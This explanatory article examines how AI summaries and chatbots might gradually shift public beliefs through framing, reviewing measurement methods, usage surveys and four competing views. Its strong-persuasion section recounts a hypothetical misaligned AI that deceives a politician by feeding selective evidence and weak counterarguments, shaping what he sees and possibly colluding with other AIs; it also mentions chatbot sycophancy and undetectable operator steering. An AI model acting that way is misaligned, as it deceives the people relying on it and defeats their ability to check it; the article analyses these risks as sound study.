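# Gradual influence of AI systems on human beliefs and framing without superhuman capability

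## Terms and measures of gradual influence

Gradual influence is a change in belief or framing that builds up over many interactions with AI systems, each with a small effect. Systems such as ChatGPT summarise the news, answer questions about politics and history, and help people word what they write. Each task involves choosing what to mention, what to put first and which words to use, and these choices can slightly shift a reader's opinion. This concern differs from the more familiar one that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, and researchers disagree about how large the cumulative effect is.

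Suppose a parliament passes a law that makes food-delivery companies insure their riders, and two accurate summaries of it are written. One reads: "Parliament voted yesterday to give 40,000 delivery riders accident cover, after a year in which 300 of them needed hospital treatment." The other reads: "Parliament voted yesterday to make delivery companies buy accident insurance for riders, which will add about 30 cents to each order and new paperwork for small firms." Someone who sees only the first will probably think of the law as a protection, and someone who sees only the second will probably think of it as a cost. An AI system can favour either framing without inventing anything. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) uses a similar pair for regulation in general: a safeguard framing (consumer protection, accountability, long-term stability) and a burden framing (compliance cost,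 overhead, lost flexibility).

### Framing

Framing means selecting and emphasizing some aspects of an issue so that people more readily interpret it one way than another. Researchers use the term both for rewording a fact and for choosing which facts to present.

Rewording is equivalence framing, and its standard demonstration is the disease problem of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% took the certain option. Another group faced the same programmes with the outcomes worded as deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies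 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Now only 22% took the certain option. Two hundred saved out of 600 is 400 dead, so the wording alone seems to have moved the choice by 50 percentage points. (Some psychologists object that people may hear "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved", in which case the two versions aren't quite equivalent.)

Names can have a similar effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People played differently when the experimenters called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Stock Market Game", although the game was the same.

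Emphasis framing means choosing which facts to stress. *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (Entman, 1993) gives the usual account, in which a writer selects some aspects of reality and makes them more salient, thereby promoting a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or credit, and what to do about it. The two summaries of the insurance law differ in what they present as the problem, which is injured riders in one and costs in the other.

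In the disease problem, both groups had the same information, so a difference in their choices looks like an error. In the insurance case, the readers learned different things, and it is reasonable to think better of a law after learning that 300 riders went to hospital. An effect of emphasis framing therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. AI summaries influence readers mostly through emphasis framing, and the 50-point difference in the disease problem is a poor guide to the size of that influence, because nobody had a prior opinion about the imaginary disease.

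Dütting and colleagues put the distinction between a frame and a piece of evidence into mathematics. In their model a frame $c$ gives the reader a starting belief $\mu_c(\omega)$ about each possible state of the world $\omega$. Evidence $s$ then arrives, with probability $\pi(s|\omega)$ in each state, and the reader updates by Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_c(\omega|s)=\frac{\mu_c(\omega)\,\pi(s|\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu_c(\omega')\,\pi(s|\omega')}$$

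Suppose the safeguard framing leaves one reader 60% confident that the law will do more good than harm, and the burden framing leaves another 45% confident. Both then read the same study, whose result is twice as likely if the law does more good than harm as it is otherwise. The first reader rises to 75% and the second to about 62%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they are still about 13 points apart. Enough further evidence would bring them together, but only by outweighing their different starting points.

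The model separates framing from evidence more cleanly than real summaries do. Dütting and colleagues define a frame as something the sender chooses before learning the facts, so it carries no information about them. The sentence about 300 hospital cases is partly frame and partly evidence, and a reader can't easily tell which is which.

### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind by giving reasons or appeals that the person can recognise as such. A newspaper editorial against the insurance law is persuasion, and its readers know to be on guard. Someone who asks a chatbot what parliament did yesterday has not asked for an argument and may not notice that the order of the facts favours one side. The chatbot's answer may also not be an attempt to change anyone's mind.

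Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, typically by hiding what is going on or exploiting a known weakness. Philosophers disagree about whether it must be intentional. Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive of the person who passes it on. A summary that gave the number of insured riders as 80,000 would be misinformation that a fact-checker could catch, but both summaries above would pass a fact-check.

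Several of these terms can apply to the same text. If a company instructs its chatbot to stress the costs of regulation and conceals the instruction, it is using framing to manipulate. The resulting slant is also a prompted bias, because it comes from instructions to the model. A bias that comes from the model's training rather than the prompt is called latent.

Camargo gives a short proof that it can be impossible to establish the source of a slant from outside the system. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an operator can add a score to every word before the system picks one. If each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the wanted probability to the original one, the output follows the wanted pattern exactly, provided the model originally gave every word in that pattern some chance. A differently trained model with no added scores could produce the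 same pattern, so an auditor cannot tell from the output alone which of the two is at work. The paper is theoretical and gives no evidence that any company does this, but its result is a good reason to measure a text's effect on readers before arguing about anyone's motives.

### What "without superhuman capability" leaves

Superhuman persuasion would be the ability to change minds more effectively than the most persuasive humans could under the same conditions. The question of gradual influence is what could happen even if no AI system had this ability, and no single summary, answer or suggestion affected a reader more than an able human writer could have in the same space. Some systems may exceed that limit.

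Under this assumption the total depends on:

- the per-contact effect, meaning the change in opinion that one summary, answer, suggestion or conversation causes
- reach, the share of a population that has any such contact
- repetition, the number of contacts each person has over a given period
- persistence, the share of a per-contact effect that remains after a stated time
- common direction, the degree to which the contacts push the same way.

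Only the per-contact effect is limited to human levels, so any large total has to come from the other four quantities. A value near zero for one of them can cancel out the others. For example, reaching a billion readers matters little if each forgets by the evening and never comes back. Calculating how far repeated small effects add up, and how far they fade between contacts, requires measured values for persistence.

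Common direction is the easiest aspect of gradual influence to overlook. Suppose every answer about the insurance law moves its reader by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If half the answers push toward the law and half against it, the average opinion stays the same, although every reader has moved. If the split is 60 to 40, the average shifts by 0.4 points. Newspapers with opposing editors partly cancel each other's influence. A handful of AI models answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and whether their influence also cancels out depends on their directional bias, a tendency to move texts or answers on a topic toward the same side, averaged over many cases. Camargo describes steering as making the favoured framing more probable and the rival one less probable, but not impossible, so a user would still sometimes see both.

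### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers can measure the effect of reading a summary by randomly assigning people to read it. Without random assignment, readers and non-readers may already differ in their views, because people choose what they read, and someone who dislikes regulation may be more likely to open the article about its costs. In a study of 2,000 people, for example, a researcher could randomly pick half to read the burden summary and have the other half, the control group, read about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the law from 0 to 100. If the readers of the summary average 48 and the control group averages 51, the per-contact effect is 3 points against the law. Experiments with AI summaries of historical events have followed this general plan.

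A different sample of people would have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), the 95% interval here runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points against the law. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 experiments out of 100. With only 200 participants, the same 3-point difference would have an interval from about 11 points against the law to 5 points in favour, which is too wide to show the direction of the effect, so detecting an effect this small requires a larger experiment.

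A point is one step on a rating scale, and a change in points is averaged over everyone who answered. A percentage point measures a change in the share of people who give some answer, so a fall in support for a law from 50% to 48% of voters is a drop of 2 percentage points. Points can't be converted to percentage points at a fixed rate, because a 3-point drop in the average rating changes many votes if many people are near the middle of the scale and almost none if few are. Scales also differ in length, so a shift of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 covers as much of the range as a shift of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

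The measured effect also depends on the choice of control group. If the control group had read the safeguard summary instead, the experiment would have measured the difference between the two framings, perhaps double the effect of either. Testing whether the AI's effect is superhuman requires a comparison with a summary by a skilled human.

### Small shifts and close votes

In a referendum with a million voters, the insurance law might pass by 504,000 to 496,000. If 5,000 supporters switched sides, a shift of half a percentage point, it would fail by 2,000. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, would not detect that shift. The same shift would not change the result of a vote that stood at 60 to 40.

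The change also couldn't be detected in a single voter, because a person who rates the law twice, a month apart, may easily give answers several points apart for no reason. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread. One voter in 200 may have changed sides, or everyone may have cooled slightly toward the law, with only the nearly undecided voting differently as a result. Dütting and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold effect. When the evidence a reader will receive is fixed, the sender's expected payoff generally jumps at certain starting beliefs, because the reader's best action changes there. A tiny change in framing then either leaves the reader's action unchanged or switches it entirely.

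### How many people use AI for information

The largest usage figure comes from OpenAI itself, whose *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) gives the same number for ChatGPT, along with more than 100 million paying subscribers. This figure includes people who use ChatGPT for any purpose, such as recipes or computer code, so surveys are a better guide to its use for news and politics.

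The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In October, it asked 5,273 adults about the midterm elections for *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). International figures come from *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly news report. The polling firm YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for that report.

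| Use of AI | Share | Respondents | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read AI summaries in search results | about 60% | US adults, February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots to search for information | about 40% | US adults, February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Get news from chatbots | 13% | US adults, February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots for news weekly | 10% (7% a year earlier) | International, 2026 | Reuters Institute |
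| Use chatbots for election information | 8% | US adults, October 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| Call AI their main source of news | 1% | International, 2026 | Reuters Institute |

These numbers depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that, when asked in 2025 how often they got news from chatbots, 9% of respondents answered often or sometimes and another 16% answered rarely. The 13% figure from 2026 comes from a different question, so the two surveys can't show a trend.

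The smaller the share of voters an influence reaches, the less it shifts the overall vote. If a chatbot conversation shifted the votes of the 8% by 2 percentage points toward one party, the overall vote would shift by 0.16 points, assuming the 8% vote at the same rate as everyone else. Search summaries reach more than seven times as many people, though a few lines of summary probably influence a reader less than a long conversation does. Four in ten of the 8%, or about 3% of US adults, want suggestions on how to vote. A much larger share of them, 71%, use chatbots to check claims they have seen elsewhere, so the answers also have some influence on how they judge other sources.

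People who get news from chatbots aren't typical of the public. The Reuters Institute finds that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. Weekly use is 16% among people on the far left and 15% among those on the far right. People with firm political views are probably harder to move than the average reader. But 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, and many never see what an answer left out. In the 27 markets where the Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

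NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one of these conversations. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed several positions of Senator Shelley Moore Capito and noted that Rachel Fetty Anderson had less detailed material publicly available. That may be entirely fair, but it still leaves one candidate described more fully than the other. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR he also worried that a chatbot might select material that strengthens the user's existing leaning. Such influence would push voters in different directions, so it could move the two sides further apart without changing the average view.

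## Four views of gradual AI influence

Most people who write about gradual AI influence accept that one AI summary can move one reader's opinion a little, but they disagree about the consequences. On the accumulation view, small shifts build up until they change what a whole society believes. On the limited-effects view, opinion is hard to move, so most of the influence fades or never reaches anybody. On the expert-opinion view, AI systems do move people, but mostly toward what specialists think, which is largely good. On the strong-persuasion view, the serious danger comes instead from systems that persuade better than humans do.

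### The accumulation view

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute describe a harm they call careless speech. A chatbot's answer can sound helpful and confident while containing a small error, a misleading reference or a one-sided choice of facts. One such answer does little damage, but the three worry that many of them, over years, will degrade what people know and make it more uniform.

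AI systems can gradually influence people's beliefs without anyone lying. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for the influence of opinions built into a language model. In their experiment, a slanted writing assistant shifted writers' opinions, and many of the writers didn't notice the slant. Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale University, and his colleagues found that AI summaries of historical events could shift readers' opinions even when nobody had asked for a slant.

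The argument has four premises:

1. Every summary, answer or suggested sentence involves choices of emphasis, and a model can make those choices in one direction more often than the other.
2. People seldom notice, so they don't discount the text as they would discount an editorial.
3. A few systems make similar choices for a very large number of people, day after day.
4. Part of each shift survives until the next one arrives.

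If all four are true, public opinion drifts toward the systems' slant, even though no single interaction would alarm anyone who looked at it.

Several writers have focused on the third premise. In *AI Is Transforming Politics, Much Like Social Media Did*, Podimata (2025) describes chatbots as already influencing what voters learn about candidates and issues. According to StartupNiti's summary of a May 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, Andrew Sorota and Josh Hendler expect assistants to become the main interface through which Americans form political beliefs, which would give model developers considerable influence over those beliefs. The 2026 surveys don't show assistants in that role yet, although most US adults already read AI summaries in search results.

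None of the premises mentions intelligence. Aza Raskin, a technologist quoted at length in Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality*, calls social media humanity's "first contact with AI". That AI only chose which posts to show, but he blames even this crude system for polarization and for the loss of a shared sense of what is true. How much of this social media caused is disputed, but his reasoning doesn't need a clever machine. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from a much calmer starting point in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents, and class them with older technologies, such as pictures, that let people use what others have learned. If they are right, the useful comparison for a chatbot's influence is with that of a new medium, which can change what people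 think about without being able to win an argument.

The drift could also do harm without producing absurd beliefs. If people became slightly worse at weighing evidence as a group, they would be slower to recognise every other problem they have, as well as the drift itself. A modest decline of this kind seems much more plausible than AI propaganda driving a population mad.

The weak point is the fourth premise, which is central to the view but tends to get the least argument. Jakesch and colleagues showed that a slanted assistant can shift people's views, but not that the shift lasts six months. The view could also become impossible to refute. If the influence is too small to notice in a person and too slow to notice in an opinion poll, the view's proponents can treat the lack of visible change as what they predicted. To avoid this, they have to say in advance what would count against them.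 A good candidate is an experiment in which one group uses a slanted assistant for several months, another uses a balanced one, and the two groups do not differ at the end.

Newspapers, search engines and a neighbour explaining the new insurance law also choose what to emphasize. An AI summary does harm only to the extent that it is worse than what people would otherwise have read or heard, or that it replaces many different slants with one. Wachter and colleagues have an answer to this objection, because uniformity is part of what they fear. But their argument then depends much more on many summaries slanting the same way than on flaws in any one of them.

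### The limited-effects view

The limited-effects view is older than AI. Its most detailed defence as applied to AI is *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), which reviews the elections of 2023 and 2024. Nearly half the world's population could vote in those elections, and commentators had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" of deepfakes and automated propaganda. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered far less than familiar factors such as politicians' willingness to lie.

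They give reasons to think this wasn't luck. A message can change a vote only if it reaches the voter, the voter trusts it, and it outweighs loyalties that often formed early in life. Most messages fail at one of these stages. Suppose a chatbot's answer moves people by 4 points in a laboratory, where researchers pay everyone to read it. If only a tenth of the public ever sees such an answer, and only half of them trust it enough to be affected, the average shift across the public is 0.2 points, before accounting for the effect fading or people hearing the other side.

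Research on campaigns supports this pessimism about persuasion. Candidates and their allies spent $1.35 billion on advertising with Google and Meta in the 2024 US presidential election, and the whole election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose work Simon and Altay cite, pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero. Another team ran an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters and found small effects on turnout. A third team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or how favourably people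 saw the candidates.

Commercial advertising does only a little better. Simon and Altay cite a review of several hundred estimates in which raising a brand's advertising budget by 1% typically raised its sales by about 0.1%, and the return was falling over time.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, puts more weight on attention. Most people consume relatively little political news, and the paper predicts that this will remain true when AI is everywhere. AI makes text easy to produce, but it doesn't give people more time for politics or more interest in it. The paper therefore expects AI to reinforce existing habits, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale.

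If that is right, the widespread worry about AI's influence needs explaining. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion, and they offer two explanations for such concern. First, people reliably believe that others are easier to influence than they are themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Second, societies tend to overreact to each new technology in turn, a pattern that the psychologist Amy Orben named the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics.

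This case is strong for elections but weaker for summaries. In a general election each side advertises against the other, so removing every political advertisement from someone's feed removes both parties' messages. The average effect on the candidates' popularity could be zero because advertising does nothing, or because the two sides cancel out. When a language model leans the same way for everybody, the conversation contains no equivalent opposing source to offset it. Voters also know that campaign advertisements are meant to persuade them. A person who asks a chatbot why rents have gone up has chosen the topic, wants an answer, and may have no party loyalty that already determines their view.

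That last point complicates the argument from scarce attention. People who follow little politics receive few political messages, but they also know fewer facts that might contradict the ones they do receive. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that political actors no longer need clever psychological profiles, because they can shape attitudes by generating large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. Volume alone may not work, since, as Simon and Altay would reply, a person can still read only one thing at a time. But a search summary appears in front of someone who is already looking for information, so it doesn't compete for attention the way a leaflet does.

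The failure of the 2024 predictions justifies distrust of people who predicted catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence about slow changes in framing. The predictions concerned sudden, deliberate interference with a particular vote. Simon and Altay found little visible effect of AI in 2024, but a drift that takes ten years would also have been hard to see that year, and nobody can compare the actual elections with identical ones held without AI. Simon and Altay note that researchers of mass communication long ago replaced the idea of strong direct effects with smaller, indirect ones, including framing.

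In the opinion article *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that experiments have shown advanced models to be persuasive, mainly because they produce arguments dense with information. He doubts that the results carry over to ordinary life, where people aren't paid to listen and can avoid what they dislike. He worries more that governments, politicians and news organisations will use AI carelessly and that public trust in them will erode. That would also be a slow, cumulative effect on belief, which brings Simon closer to the people he criticises, but it would come from people's knowledge that institutions use AI and wouldn't require any slant in a summary.

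*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also makes an exception for state control over AI development, which it expects to create a risk that governments will embed their preferred narratives in the technology. The usual reasons for small effects, above all competition, are weakest when there is only one supplier.

### The expert-opinion view

The philosopher Dan Williams set out the expert-opinion view in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay of 3 March 2026. He argues that social media was a democratising technology, which shifted power from experts and editors to ordinary people, with their biases and favourite ways of talking. But he calls language models "a technocratising force" because they move influence back toward experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

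According to Hvylya, Williams's essay started from an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which make people's pictures of reality less alike, and converging ones, which make them more alike. The printing press was diverging because it spread Protestant ideas quickly and let scholars compare texts and find contradictions between them. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three national newscasts, and with so few competitors, none of them gained much by being different.

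Matthews puts language models in the converging group. His example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people on the social network X often use to settle disputes. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives who read the exchange. Matthews says that other companies' models give similar responses. He argues that developers train their models in basically the same way on very similar text, so the models end up with a similar picture of the world and give roughly the same answer to everyone until a user supplies some context.

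Williams adds a reason why people might listen. A human expert has limited time and may be condescending. A chatbot can respond to the particular doubt that one person has about vaccines, and go on responding for an hour without sounding annoyed or superior. Williams thinks this partly explains why chatbots have reduced some people's belief in conspiracy theories. His argument has roughly this form:

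1. Language models give answers that are closer to expert opinion than what people find on social media.
2. They give similar answers to people of every political persuasion.
3. They explain those answers patiently and politely, so people accept more from them than they would from an expert.
4. People increasingly ask them instead of relying on social media.

On this view, public opinion will move toward expert opinion and become less divided. Williams connects this with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed about a century ago that societies set up "intelligence bureaus" to assemble facts and explain them to citizens. Hvylya reports that Williams thinks commercial chatbots now do this job in a form Lippmann could never have imagined.

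Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) made a similar case on 23 March, and five days later John Burn-Murdoch published "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" in the Financial Times. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his evidence uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. A reply in UnHerd (2026) called his analysis questionable by the standards of social science, although UnHerd has also published a sympathetic version of Williams's argument. Even if his method is sound, comparing the positions of chatbots and social media users can show only the direction in which chatbots might push readers, and their actual effect on readers needs separate evidence.

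Before ChatGPT was released, the University of Michigan's Technology Assessment Project (2022) predicted the opposite effect. It expected language models to help each community gather information that suited its own interests and values, which would weaken expert authority and erode shared reality.

Its prediction could still come true if the products change. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, base their objection on how companies make money. Facebook wanted people to spend more time on the site, and divisive posts turned out to hold their attention, though the company hadn't set out to polarize anyone. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at an annualized rate of more than $100 million. The company says that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel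 think this misses the point, because a company that earns money from attention has a reason to build a chatbot people enjoy talking to, and people enjoy agreement. Chatbots already show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

They also point out that in the experiments that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, researchers had designed the chatbot to challenge the user with evidence. That bias toward the evidence was prompted, while the expert-opinion view needs a latent bias, which would appear when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question. Williams's supporters can answer that accuracy is profitable too. OpenAI also sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, and a person who pays for it to help with her work has good reason to cancel if it flatters her into mistakes. It is hard to say which incentive will be stronger, and the answer could easily differ between office software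 and companionship.

The claim that everybody gets the same answer may not stay true either. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes projects to give each person an assistant that learns their tastes and values and repackages information to match, which would leave every user in a separate bubble. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most hadn't changed significantly in response to Washington's shifting politics. The exception was Grok, which is a problem for Matthews because Grok is his best example. Brookings also found that some newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are making the field more politically divided. Matthews says sycophancy gives him the most pause. He suspects it leads to serious delusions only in a minority of users, after very long conversations,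 but admits he doesn't know this.

A different objection is that opinions will converge but perhaps should not, because experts are sometimes wrong together. If every chatbot repeats the current consensus on a diet or an economic policy, critics of that consensus will find it harder to get a hearing, even when they are right. Matthews acknowledges that television brought Americans together around a consensus that was "inherently limited and slanted". In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of civil rights activists in Alabama, and a few years later the same opinions were acceptable on air.

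This is in some tension with Williams's earlier work. *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Williams, 2025) argued that social media had mostly revealed opinions people already held, and that critics who blame it for populism overstate how easily the public can be manipulated. If people are so hard to manipulate, it is unclear why chatbots would change their minds. Williams's best answer is probably that people resist tricks better than they resist good reasons, and that chatbots succeed because they supply evidence. This position is coherent, but it implies that framing without new evidence should have little effect, which experiments can test.

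### The strong-persuasion view

The strong-persuasion view comes mostly from people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this view in some detail. (A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) The post considers what would happen if an AI system that outperforms humans at every job a person could do remotely tried to make a politician believe something false.

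In its main example, the false belief is that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. The AI mentions this in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else. Over a month, the politician also encounters a think-tank report, some emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff, all of which trace back in part to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments. Its advice on other subjects has been excellent, and the one time the politician ignored it, on an infrastructure bill, the result was an expensive mistake.

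In the post's example, officials who rely on a very capable assistant will do better than those who don't, so they have a strong incentive to trust its claims, true or false. They can't check everything, because checking takes time and officials who are slower lose to their rivals. The assistant also filters what they see, so it influences the evidence they would use to check it. The post concludes that such an AI could convince most people of things well outside ordinary opinion, though it probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

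The post then replies to three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly. The post replies that they already use it, citing the Pentagon's announcement in January 2026 that it would bring Grok into its network. The second is that people are stubborn, to which the post replies that the incentive to trust a good adviser doesn't depend on the particular belief. The third is that the truth will come out, perhaps because another company's AI exposes the lie. The post points to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. It adds that a second AI might not be in a position to notice the lie, and that a politician whose two best advisers contradict each other may simply carry on as before.

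A system only slightly more persuasive than a human could also have a large effect if its advantage compounds. Suppose each reader of one message passes it on to one new person on average, and each reader of a better-written message passes it on to 1.1. By the twentieth round, the second message reaches about 6.7 times as many new people ($1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$). The system might not even need to persuade the public, since it could win over a few capable people in the right positions whose actions would extend its influence.

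The main difficulty is that other people react. They can stop listening to machines that keep beating them in arguments, and those harmed by a lie have good reason to fight back. The real second message would also run out of new readers, or meet a rival that someone had improved just as much. Some sceptics add that machines are unlikely to dominate persuasion because humans have competed at it for as long as they have had language, though experiments are a better guide to this than speculation about evolution. The LessWrong post also assumes a hard case, in which the AI is trying to deceive, developers have failed to train this out, and different AI systems may collude. Someone who rejects those assumptions has little reason to accept its conclusion.

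In the example, the AI gets its way by being trusted and by choosing which evidence to show. The second method is emphasis framing, and the author partly recognizes this, writing that persuasion may often consist of highlighting some facts and ignoring others, with no explicit lie. A human chief of staff with no special gift for rhetoric could do much the same, and some presumably have. The AI in this story is dangerous because of its position and because the same AI advises the politician, the staff and the constituents. The strong-persuasion view is therefore closer to the accumulation view than its name suggests.

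### Which views can be true together

The accumulation and expert-opinion views rely on the same mechanism, in which AI systems move large numbers of people in a common direction and the effect lasts. Williams is hopeful and Wachter and colleagues are worried mainly because they expect different content from the systems, or judge uniformity differently. Both could be right, since chatbots could improve what people believe about vaccines while narrowing what people think about on questions that have no expert answer. Evidence that the shifts vanish within a day would weaken both views equally.

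The expert-opinion view clashes most directly with the limited-effects view, but both could be partly right. Simon and Altay report that fact-checking reliably corrects false beliefs but has a negligible effect on how people feel about candidates and how they intend to vote. Chatbots might do the same. People would then know more about immigration but vote as they did before, which would fit both Williams's view of factual beliefs and Simon and Altay's view of elections.

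The accumulation and limited-effects views are also compatible, as long as neither is overstated. A drift of 2 points over five years on the regulation of delivery companies would hardly interest a campaign strategist, and it would be consistent with everything Simon and Altay say about 2024, but it might still decide whether the insurance law passes. The views conflict when proponents of accumulation predict large changes in firmly held opinions, or when proponents of limited effects infer from the weak effects of advertising that framing in everyday answers must have weak effects too.

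The strong-persuasion view mostly concerns systems with more ability, more authority and worse goals than today's summarisers. A person can therefore think both that AI summaries barely matter in 2026 and that a misaligned adviser would be very dangerous. But the usual reasons to expect limited effects, such as crowded attention and old loyalties, would also hinder a brilliant persuader. Anyone who holds both positions has to explain what would remove these obstacles, and gradual reliance on AI is the obvious candidate. The expert-opinion view describes how people might reasonably come to trust AI systems that are usually right, and the adviser in the LessWrong example exploits that trust.

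### The questions that divide the views

Much of the dispute is over facts that research can establish. One is how far a typical summary moves its reader's opinion. The shift might be half a point or five points, and it may well differ between a reader with a party loyalty and one who has never thought about the subject. Whether its size matters depends on how long it lasts. If nine-tenths of a shift is gone by the following week, daily contact could keep opinion slightly away from where it would otherwise be, but the shifts couldn't keep accumulating.

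The hopeful and the worried disagree about the direction of AI influence. Researchers have to find out whether models lean toward experts, toward one political side or toward whatever the user already thinks, since these would have very different consequences. A lean toward experts would support Williams's view on content, while a lean toward each user's own opinion would polarize people, as Brady and Finkel fear.

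An AI system's framing may spread through friends or newspapers to people who never use a chatbot, and later models may learn from text that earlier models helped to write. Surveys of chatbot users would then understate the framing's reach, though they would overstate its importance if conversation between people brings in other views and dilutes it.

The strong-persuasion view predicts that more capable models will be much more influential, whereas Farrell and colleagues' comparison with older media suggests that reach and habit matter more than capability. Capability may matter a great deal in a debate but hardly at all in a three-line summary.

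The four views also differ on how errors would be corrected. On the limited-effects view, competing sources correct them, as they always have. Wachter and colleagues would place legal duties on the companies, and a company can at least change its model for every user at once, for better or worse. The expert-opinion view has a gap here, because someone outside the consensus has to notice when it is wrong. In the LessWrong example, correction fails altogether because the politician uses the AI to check its own output.

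## Earlier research on slow influence by media and technology

Researchers have looked for slow influence since the 1940s, first in newspapers, radio and television and later in search engines and social media feeds. They have generally found that media seldom convert a committed voter but can change which problems people worry about and which facts they know. These studies didn't involve AI assistants, so how well their findings apply to assistants depends on how closely assistants resemble the older media.

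### Newspapers and television

A study of the 1940 US presidential election did much to establish the limited-effects view. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the campaign, and found that only about 8% switched from one candidate to the other. This finding left open whether the press had changed something other than votes.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw proposed that the press influences how important people think an issue is, even if it doesn't change their position on it. During the 1968 campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts gave each issue in the same weeks. The voters' priorities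 and the media's had a correlation of .967 for major stories and .979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, as McCombs and Shaw themselves point out. They compare voters as a group with the media as a group, on only five issues. Editors may have been following their readers' concerns, or editors and readers may both have been reacting to the same war and riots. McCombs and Shaw reply that most voters could follow the campaign only through the media. That is a fair point about the campaign, but a family with a son in Vietnam didn't need a newspaper to know that the war mattered.

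Experiments later supplied better evidence of cause. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder reported showing volunteers edited evening newscasts over several days. Volunteers whose newscasts contained extra stories about weaknesses in US defence came to rank defence as a more important problem. Studies outside the laboratory have also found correlations between news coverage and public concerns over longer periods, though these are lower than in Chapel Hill. In a later review, McCombs reports that most are .50 or higher, and that news magazine coverage across the 1960s had a correlation of .78 with what Americans told the Gallup Poll was the country's most important problem.

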